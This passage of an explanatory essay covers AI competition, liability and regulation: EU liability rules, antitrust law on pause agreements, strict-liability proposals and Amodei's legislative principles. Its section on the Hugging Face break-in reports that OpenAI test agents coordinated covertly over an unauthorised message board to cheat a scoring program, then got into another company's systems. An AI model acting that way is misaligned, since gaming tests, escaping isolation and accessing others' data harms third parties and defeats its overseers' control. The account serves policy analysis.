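- The families would have to prove that the models were defective and that the defect caused the deaths. But if technical complexity made this excessively difficult, the court would presume what they had shown to be likely, and the companies would have to rebut it.
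- If several companies were liable, the families could collect the full amount from any one of them, which could then seek contributions from the others.
- The criminals' part in the attack would not reduce what the companies owed.
- In judging whether a model was defective, the court would consider how it could be expected to work with other products.

The last rule would help if the criminals had needed all five models and someone could have foreseen the combination. A company can escape liability by proving that the defect could not have been discovered given the state of scientific knowledge. The hospitals could not use the directive to recover their own losses, because it compensates only natural persons. It also excludes property used only for professional purposes, damage to professional data, and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

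A companion law, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled some of these gaps. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to help victims, including businesses, who sued over another party's fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Businesses harmed by AI must therefore rely mostly on each country's ordinary law of negligence and contract.

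### The break-in at Hugging Face

These questions arose in a real case in July 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with fewer safeguards than it gives customers. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in the break-in.

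The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could cheat it. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They assumed the program would check how they had found their answers, but OpenAI's version had no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, by Hugging Face's account, the agents reached five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also downloaded four private code repositories.

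None of this would give Hugging Face a claim under the new European rules, even if they had already applied, because it is a company and the data were used professionally. The model chiefly responsible was also for internal research and never on the market. In a California negligence suit, however, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that no human had directed the agents.

### Who has accepted responsibility?

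OpenAI accepted much of the blame. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the incident "should never have occurred". The company admits that it did not apply the protections it uses for customers, and that its system for monitoring models' reasoning was not running on these tests. The version of that system in use by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

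Unlike the tug owner, who had never bought the radio, OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, so it will struggle to argue that monitoring was unavailable or too expensive. Its lawyers could fairly reply that OpenAI improved the system afterwards, with hindsight, and that the July version might have missed the attack.

One OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the same kind of activity, and Axios reports that on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. The leaders who handled another incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI attributes this to weaknesses in how staff passed on warnings, and blames no individual in its public account.

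This is the problem of many hands inside one company, but it does not necessarily defeat a claim. Employers are generally liable for their employees' careless work, so Hugging Face would not have to identify the person who should have stopped the test. Some American courts have also treated a company as knowing everything its employees knew between them. An appeals court upheld a bank's criminal conviction on that basis in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987).

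The designers of the test, ExploitGym, bear little responsibility. METR says they included impossible tasks unintentionally, because it's hard to tell whether a software flaw can be exploited. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Under AB 316, OpenAI could offer the impossible tasks as evidence that others shared the fault. But OpenAI had the results, chose to keep running the tasks and built the enclosure that failed.

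Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew the source. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. A lack of intent matters most in criminal law, since the main American hacking statute generally requires somebody to have intended the unauthorised access, while negligence requires no intent.

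The most direct dispute over competition is California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calling the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that put growth and speed ahead of safety. An OpenAI spokesman said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models hacked real systems during tests. OpenAI's defence is close to the tug owner's. It may show that the problem is hard, but it can't settle whether OpenAI took enough care.

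Bonta and OpenAI could both be right. Competition may produce a culture of speed, as Coxon's complaint on leaving Anthropic suggests, but the company still decides whether to monitor a dangerous test.

### What the authorities have done

California's suit makes two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its precautions. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 times it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these were OpenAI's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed attacks. In one alleged case, from June, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites. If people at OpenAI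 knew about that at the time, they had even more reason to foresee what happened in July.

The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted every misleading statement separately. California also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and wants court orders that would change how the company works. No court has ruled on any of this yet.

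The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents in October. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and that the FTC also intends to make senior executives testify. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already suggested that developers should be liable if the agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack somebody. Such an investigation can end in a lawsuit, a settlement or no action.

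The Senate inquiry may change hands before it reaches a conclusion. Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Altman on 9 September with 16 questions and a deadline of 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He accused OpenAI of letting the tests continue when it knew its agents were misbehaving. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* notes that METR's review, which Hawley cited, did not examine when OpenAI found out. OpenAI's report shows that some staff had seen warning signs, but it does not show that anyone understood them.

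In January, Democrat Maggie Hassan will take over the full Senate Homeland Security Committee. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* reports that one of her first hearings will be about AI risks. The committee can force companies to produce documents and embarrass them in public, but it can't award damages.

### Harm to nobody in particular

Hugging Face is at least an identifiable victim, but many of the harms that people fear from an AI race would have none. If competition raises the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, everyone is in more danger, but nobody has yet suffered an injury that they could take to court. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists. The US Supreme Court held that those whose reports the agency had not sent to anyone could not claim damages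 in federal court, because a risk that had not materialised was not enough.

AI can also cause real losses without anyone breaking the law. A translator who loses work to a chatbot can't normally sue its maker, any more than a candlemaker could have sued an electricity company. The loss of political influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear would be even harder to bring to court, because it might take decades and no single company or decision would have caused it. The European directive would not help either, since it covers only death, injury, and damage to private property and data.

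California's second claim, *public nuisance*, is one of the few legal tools suited to such harms. It concerns interference with rights that a community shares, so the state can sue without showing how much any particular resident has lost. A court can also order the defendant to remove the danger. Californian cities and counties won a nuisance case over lead paint at trial without tracing the paint in each house to its maker, and in 2019 three companies agreed to pay $305 million to settle it.

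Other courts are warier of the idea. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. It refused to extend public nuisance to the sale of lawful products, partly because almost any social problem could then become a nuisance. California's claim against OpenAI is narrower, because it concerns dangerous testing more than the sale of a product. A claim that OpenAI had caused the whole industry to race would be much harder to win, because a judge could not easily say what OpenAI must do to end the race.

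### Making near misses expensive

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat the development of the most advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Developers would then be *strictly liable*, meaning they would pay for the harm even if they had been careful.

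This could change the race. In the two-company game, a shared disaster did not deter a company that was sure its rival would rush, but only a company that rushes has to pay damages. If each company expects to pay more than the 1 it gains by rushing, each does better by being careful, whatever the other does. Strict liability also spares courts from deciding how much care was enough, which they may be badly placed to judge.

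But a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, and if everyone is dead there will be no trial. Weil's answer is to add punitive damages when a smaller accident comes from the same kind of risk. Suppose that each year a developer runs a 1 in 10 chance of a break-in that costs outsiders $5 million, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The developer and its insurers could pay at most $500 billion. The disaster then represents an average loss of $1 billion a year, of which the developer would bear only $50 million. To make it face the other $950 million, a court would have to add

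$950 million ÷ 1/10 = $9.5 billion

to the damages for each break-in. The developer would then have a financial reason to prevent the disaster, even though it could never pay for one.

That figure depends on the estimate of the risk. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 100,000, the right amount would be $950 million, and if it were 1 in 1,000, it would be $95 billion. A jury would have to choose between experts whose estimates differ by even more than that. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that they should rarely be ten or more times the ordinary damages. Nine times the damages for a $5 million break-in would be $45 million, far below $9.5 billion. Weil's scheme would probably need new legislation, and might face a constitutional challenge even then.

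Such large awards could also lead companies to hide near misses. METR says it worried that its investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. OpenAI invited METR voluntarily, but it would have had a strong reason not to if one incident could cost it billions of dollars. Aviation regulators often promise not to punish pilots who report their own mistakes, so that the regulators learn about them. Weil's proposal therefore needs some other way to make companies report what went wrong.

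### Insurance, causation and innovation

Weil would require developers to buy insurance, partly so that insurers would demand precautions. Insurers usually set premiums from records of many separate losses. No such records exist for AI catastrophes, and a single catastrophe could bankrupt every insurer at once. In 2025 some American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

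Nuclear power had a similar problem. Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has required American reactor operators to buy private insurance, and since 1975 they have also had to contribute to a common fund if any one of them has a serious accident. The insurance and the fund now come to about $16 billion, and operators owe nothing beyond that, a limit critics call a subsidy. Because operators share the fund, each has a reason to care how safely the others run their reactors. With a similar fund for AI, every developer would have to help pay for a serious accident caused by a rival's carelessness.

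Even strict liability requires a victim to show who caused the harm. That's feasible when AI agents break into a computer and leave records, but much harder when millions of AI-written messages gradually mislead voters, or when one company cuts its testing because another released early. A company can then expect to pay much less in damages than the harm it does, so rushing can become profitable again. Liability is therefore weakest against the harms that depend most on how companies interact.

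A third objection is that liability may stop useful products. Suppose a model gives the public $100 of benefits, earns its maker $10 and causes $20 of harm on average. The maker will withdraw it rather than pay the $20, although the public would be $80 better off with it. Governments could subsidise such products, but they would need to know which ones deserve a subsidy. The objection is weaker when applied to liability for dangerous testing, since a company can monitor its agents without giving up the product.

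Developers beyond a court's reach create a further difficulty. If American companies expect to pay for the harm they do and a Chinese rival doesn't, the rival gains an advantage by being careless. An American victim could sue the rival in the United States, but might never collect damages unless the rival had assets there.

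## What kinds of rules follow if competition drives the outcome?

Liability makes a company pay after it has hurt somebody. Governments can also make rules that apply beforehand, and the right rules depend on why companies rush. If competition would push anybody in the same position to rush, the rules should change what a company gains by rushing. Asking executives to be more conscientious will achieve little, because those who listen will fall behind those who don't.

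In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, appealed to AI companies' consciences in an open letter asking them to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that no company paused, and thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would. But some executives may have disagreed with the letter. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones.

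### How large must a penalty be?

In the first two-company game, each company earned 1 more by rushing than by being careful, whatever the other did. Suppose a regulator catches a company that rushes with probability *p* and fines it *F*. Rushing then costs *pF* on average, so the fine deters a company only if

*pF* > 1

If the chance of detection is 25 per cent, the fine has to be above 4, the most a company can earn in the game. At 5 per cent, it has to be above 20.

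A government can make up for weak detection with heavier fines, but only up to a point, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If each company is worth 10, no fine will work unless the regulator catches at least one offender in ten.

Inspectors can also punish the wrong company. If they catch 25 per cent of companies that rush but also fine 5 per cent of careful ones, the fine has to be more than 5 times what a company gains by rushing. If they fine 15 per cent of careful ones, it has to be more than 10 times the gain, and if they can't tell the two apart, no fine will make companies more careful. This is a serious problem for AI because experts disagree about which precautions work. A regulator can more easily check whether a company isolated a test from the internet than whether its model is safe.

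Verification can also help without fines. In the assurance game, an inspector's report that a rival is being careful may be enough to make a company careful too, though in a prisoner's dilemma the report would not change the company's choice. A rule's effect therefore depends on whether it changes companies' incentives, their information about one another, or neither.

### Rules without a regulator

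Competitors sometimes make and enforce such rules themselves. One of Ostrom's cases in *Governing the Commons* is the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where fishermen used to fight over the best spots. In the 1970s they listed the spots and began to draw lots for them each September. Every day each boat moves to the next spot, so everybody gets a turn at the good ones. A fisherman who takes a good spot out of turn will meet the man whose turn it is, so the fishermen hardly need inspectors.

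Ostrom compared lasting arrangements like this with others that had collapsed. Where cooperation lasted, it was clear who could use the resource, the rules suited local conditions, and most users could help change them. Monitors answered to the users, and penalties began small but grew for repeat offenders. People could settle disputes cheaply, and the government accepted their right to organise. Large systems consisted of smaller groups that ran their own affairs.

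Frontier developers meet some of these conditions, because they are few in number and outside evaluators could monitor them. But nobody penalises a company that breaks a promise to its rivals. The fishermen also harmed themselves if they ruined the fishery, whereas much of the harm from AI would fall on outsiders. A group of sellers that polices itself well may also be a cartel, which is why governments often refuse competitors the right to organise.

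### Why an agreement to pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. But agreements to limit output are usually illegal *per se*, meaning that a court condemns them without hearing any justification. Felstead argues that a pause is, in form, a promise between competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might well treat it as an agreement to limit output.

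The companies might lose even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, since the dangers are catastrophic and mostly threaten people who aren't their customers. But a company's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation and the risk of paying triple damages.

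The size of the risk depends on how the pause is designed. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the others stop work on similar models. The developers investigate the danger and resume work once they have met agreed safety thresholds. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Felstead assesses four versions of this scheme.

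| Version | What makes companies pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary pausing** | Public pressure on each company | Low |
| **Pausing agreement** | A contract between the companies | High |
| **Mutual auditor** | Separate contracts with one auditor | In between |
| **Legal requirement** | A law or regulation | None |

The mutual auditor is safer than a direct agreement because the companies make no contract with one another and the auditor applies objective tests. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, much as an agreement between them would. OpenAI's charter raises a similar difficulty because the company promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a careful rival that is close to building AGI. Felstead notes that OpenAI could stop competing by itself, but could hardly assist a rival without some agreement.

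The features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments and consequences for defecting, are therefore also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. The legal risk makes cooperation less attractive even to companies that want it. In the assurance game, if the risk of lawsuits lowered a company's average payoff from keeping to an agreement by half a unit, the company would need to be 75 per cent confident, rather than 50, that its rival would cooperate.

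If Congress required developers to stop when a model reached a specified level of danger, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring with one another. Felstead calls such a law the cleanest solution, but in June 2026 he didn't expect one soon. He also opposes a general exemption for AI companies, since they could use it to hide ordinary collusion.

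### The lawsuit over slowing down

On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (xAI) publicly agreed the same day. Six days later four people who pay for AI subscriptions filed a proposed class action, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that subscribers would get less for their money as a result, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination back to *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement that employees signed in July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

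The plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow down, but they want each company to answer for its own conduct. To win, they will have to show that the executives made an agreement and didn't merely express the same opinion on the same day. The case was still pending in November, when a judge refused to separate the claims against SpaceXAI from the rest, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. In that ruling, the judge did not decide whether anyone had broken the law.

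Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. But Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse.

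Antitrust officials past and present have been sceptical too. Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would keep new competitors out. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said companies don't need an exemption for legitimate safety work because the law doesn't prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any company with a specific concern. The department was also reportedly considering new guidance, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

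A 2014 antitrust policy statement reassured companies that wanted to share technical information about cyberattacks, and similar guidance could cover weaknesses in AI models. Even without such guidance, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models in 2025. So antitrust law is a poor excuse for not sharing ordinary safety information, though it is a much better reason to avoid agreements on how fast to develop AI, which the 2014 statement does not cover.

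In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about an antitrust exemption for AI developers. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought direct regulation was the best policy because the major developers had already shown that their incentives don't make them protect the public. Guidance only tells companies what federal agencies will do, so subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue.

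### What the current proposals would change

Amodei's September plan had three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. In November he added five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes them as follows:

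- Companies would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would have the same kind of access as employees.
- Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

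The table gives a rough judgement of how these and other recent measures would affect a company that is deciding whether to rush.

| Measure | Changes incentives? | Changes information? |
|---|---|---|
| **Embedded evaluators** | Slightly, through reputation | Yes |
| **Risk assessments and testing** | Only if failure has a cost | Yes |
| **Power to block a model** | Yes | No |
| **60- to 90-day wait** | Yes | No |
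| **Safety thresholds** | Yes, if a regulator enforces them | Partly |
| **Limits agreed between companies** | Only if enforceable | Only if outsiders check |
| **White House Accord** | Hardly | Hardly |
| **State audit laws** | Slightly | Yes |
| **US–China dialogue** | No | Yes, if both sides use it |

A government's power to block models would change incentives most directly. A company that skipped tests to save a month could lose far more than a month if the government then blocked its model.

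The wait reduces the time a company can gain by skipping tests, even though a company that finishes first will still be first after everyone has waited. Suppose careful tests take 45 days. Without a wait, a company that skips them can start on the next model 45 days sooner. With a 60-day wait, it gains no time by skipping them, because it could have done the tests while it waited. With the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily, it would still gain 31 days. The proposed wait would not stop a company from skipping tests to sell the model sooner, so the other rules would have to cover sales.

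The measures that mainly provide information are easier to evade. Mowshowitz supports risk assessments but doubts that anyone can write a requirement that a determined company couldn't game. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and keeps a different one "for real". In AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, says auditing is "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies publish firm details of their commitments.

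Audit laws, such as those in Illinois and California, can give outside checks a legal basis, but they change a company's incentives only to the extent that a bad audit has consequences for the company. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. That would not deter a company that expected to gain $2 million from a violation, even if it were certain to be caught, and $2 million is a small sum for a frontier developer.

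The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker still. Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed it on 29 September. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* adds that the 308-word text uses "should" throughout, names no auditors and sets no deadlines. It also says that every signatory already had such controls.

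The Accord may still have some legal effect. The FTC can act against companies that mislead customers about their conduct, so it could act against one that publicly claims to follow the Accord and doesn't. On 3 December the Justice Department announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge the compliance programmes of businesses that build or use AI. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) reports that the guidance emphasises limits on what software may do by itself, continuous monitoring and independent testing. Prosecutors consider such programmes when they decide whether to bring charges, which gives companies another reason to have one, though mostly to avoid committing existing crimes.

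In September the United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks on AI. Neither government gave up anything by agreeing, but a warning that an accident was not an attack could prevent a disaster, and regular talks might help each side judge whether the other is racing. Amodei thinks the two countries could most easily agree to ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He expects it to be harder to agree on testing models before release, harder still to agree on a speed limit for AI that improves itself, and hardest to agree on a full pause.

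No federal law contains Amodei's five principles. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that their leaders have joined calls for a bill. Punto Informatico notes in *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* that Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

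### Who would the rules protect?

Ferguson's remark about moats expresses a common objection that large companies want regulation because it hurts smaller rivals more. If complying costs $10 million a year, a company with $50 million in revenue will spend a fifth of it on compliance, while one with $50 billion will spend 0.02%. AI Central makes this argument about the Accord, which suggests that its measures might later become law. If they did, the signatories would have written the rules and already be complying with them, while smaller developers would still have to build the required teams and committees. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, similarly objected that a few powerful companies from one country would be deciding how fast the technology should advance.

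Legislators can partly answer this objection by exempting small companies. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The objection is harder to answer when companies set the limits among themselves, because they can choose limits that their competitors will struggle to meet. So it is a stronger objection to an antitrust exemption than to a law that a legislature debates in public. Companies can also capture a legislature by lobbying it, but at least voters can see the result and replace its members.

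Other critics say Amodei's principles require too little. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill that would permanently ban AI too powerful for humans to control. If a government could enforce it, such a law would change incentives more than any speed limit, but deciding which models were too powerful would require reliable tests, which nobody has yet.

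### China

American rules do not bind Chinese companies. In the two-company game, a heavy fine on A alone makes A careful, but B still rushes. A then earns nothing and B earns 4, whereas without the fine each would have earned 1. If the prisoner's dilemma describes the rivalry correctly, this is the strongest objection to one country regulating alone.

How much a country loses by slowing down depends on the size of its lead. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and then work a quarter more slowly for a year, while Chinese companies keep to the old American pace. The Americans would do nine months' work in twelve, so their lead would shrink to three months, and after a second year at that pace it would be gone. The lead would shrink less if Chinese companies relied partly on copying American advances, because they would have fewer new advances to copy. Amodei thinks that slowing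 from an extremely fast pace to a fairly fast one gives up little advantage, and he wants to protect the lead by restricting chip exports. Mowshowitz agrees that America can take reasonable precautions without losing too much.

The export restrictions make it harder to get China's cooperation. Amodei's September essay mentioned slowing China down and widening the American lead. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, presented the whole proposal as a response to Chinese competition and, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, described the plan as a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". China's government has an interest in describing it this way, but the complaint is reasonable and resembles the Soviet objection to the Baruch Plan. If the United States wants China to accept a speed limit, it will probably have to offer something in return, and relaxing the chip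 restrictions would shrink the lead that lets it slow down without falling behind.

### Is delay enough?

Barnett and colleagues would say that all these rules can only postpone full automation. If they are right, a permanent ban will fail, but pacing could still work because it is only meant to delay. Amodei thinks even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used them to make models safer. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study this behaviour directly, which they couldn't do in 2023.

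His argument depends on companies actually using the time for that work. A rule that slows every company equally might just give each of them longer to prepare the next advance. Safety thresholds work better than a fixed wait because a company can't meet them just by waiting. They also give each company a reason to put its best researchers on safety, since whoever solves the problem first may continue first.

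### Rules with names on them

Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and a few people make their most important decisions. A government could therefore aim its rules at those companies and people by name, instead of regulating the whole industry on the assumption used so far, that anyone in it would behave in much the same way. It would not have to predict how a whole market will respond, and it could investigate each company closely enough to write rules that fit.

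After the Enron scandal, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts personally, and those who knowingly certify false ones can go to prison. In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to pay $5 billion to settle an FTC privacy case. The settlement also required Zuckerberg himself to certify every quarter that the company was complying with its new privacy programme. A similar rule for AI could require Altman or Amodei to certify that nobody had switched off the monitoring during a dangerous test.

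Personal penalties can be much smaller than fines on companies and still deter. When a company pays a fine, most of the cost falls on shareholders, and the executive who took the risk may keep the bonus. Suppose a company gains 1 by rushing and its chief executive's pay rises by a hundredth of that, 0.01. If the chance of detection is 25 per cent, a personal penalty worth just over 0.04 would deter the executive, while deterring the company would take a fine of more than 4. Many founders own large stakes in their companies and want to be first for reasons other than money, so their penalties would have to be heavier. The threat of prison or a ban from the industry might still deter them.

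Rules like these can also go wrong. An executive who faces prison may avoid asking questions whose answers would incriminate them, and a company may appoint a safety officer mainly to have someone to blame. Whoever has to sign therefore needs the power to stop a test or a release. The FTC chairman also can't require anyone in China to sign.

Lawmakers can attach a personal duty to the job of chief executive without assuming that Altman or Zuckerberg is unusually reckless. The next chief executive would face the same penalty, so the duty also changes incentives, which is what rules should do if the structural argument is right. Orders against named companies are more limited, because if a law named the five leading developers and a sixth caught up, the sixth would be free to rush until the law changed.
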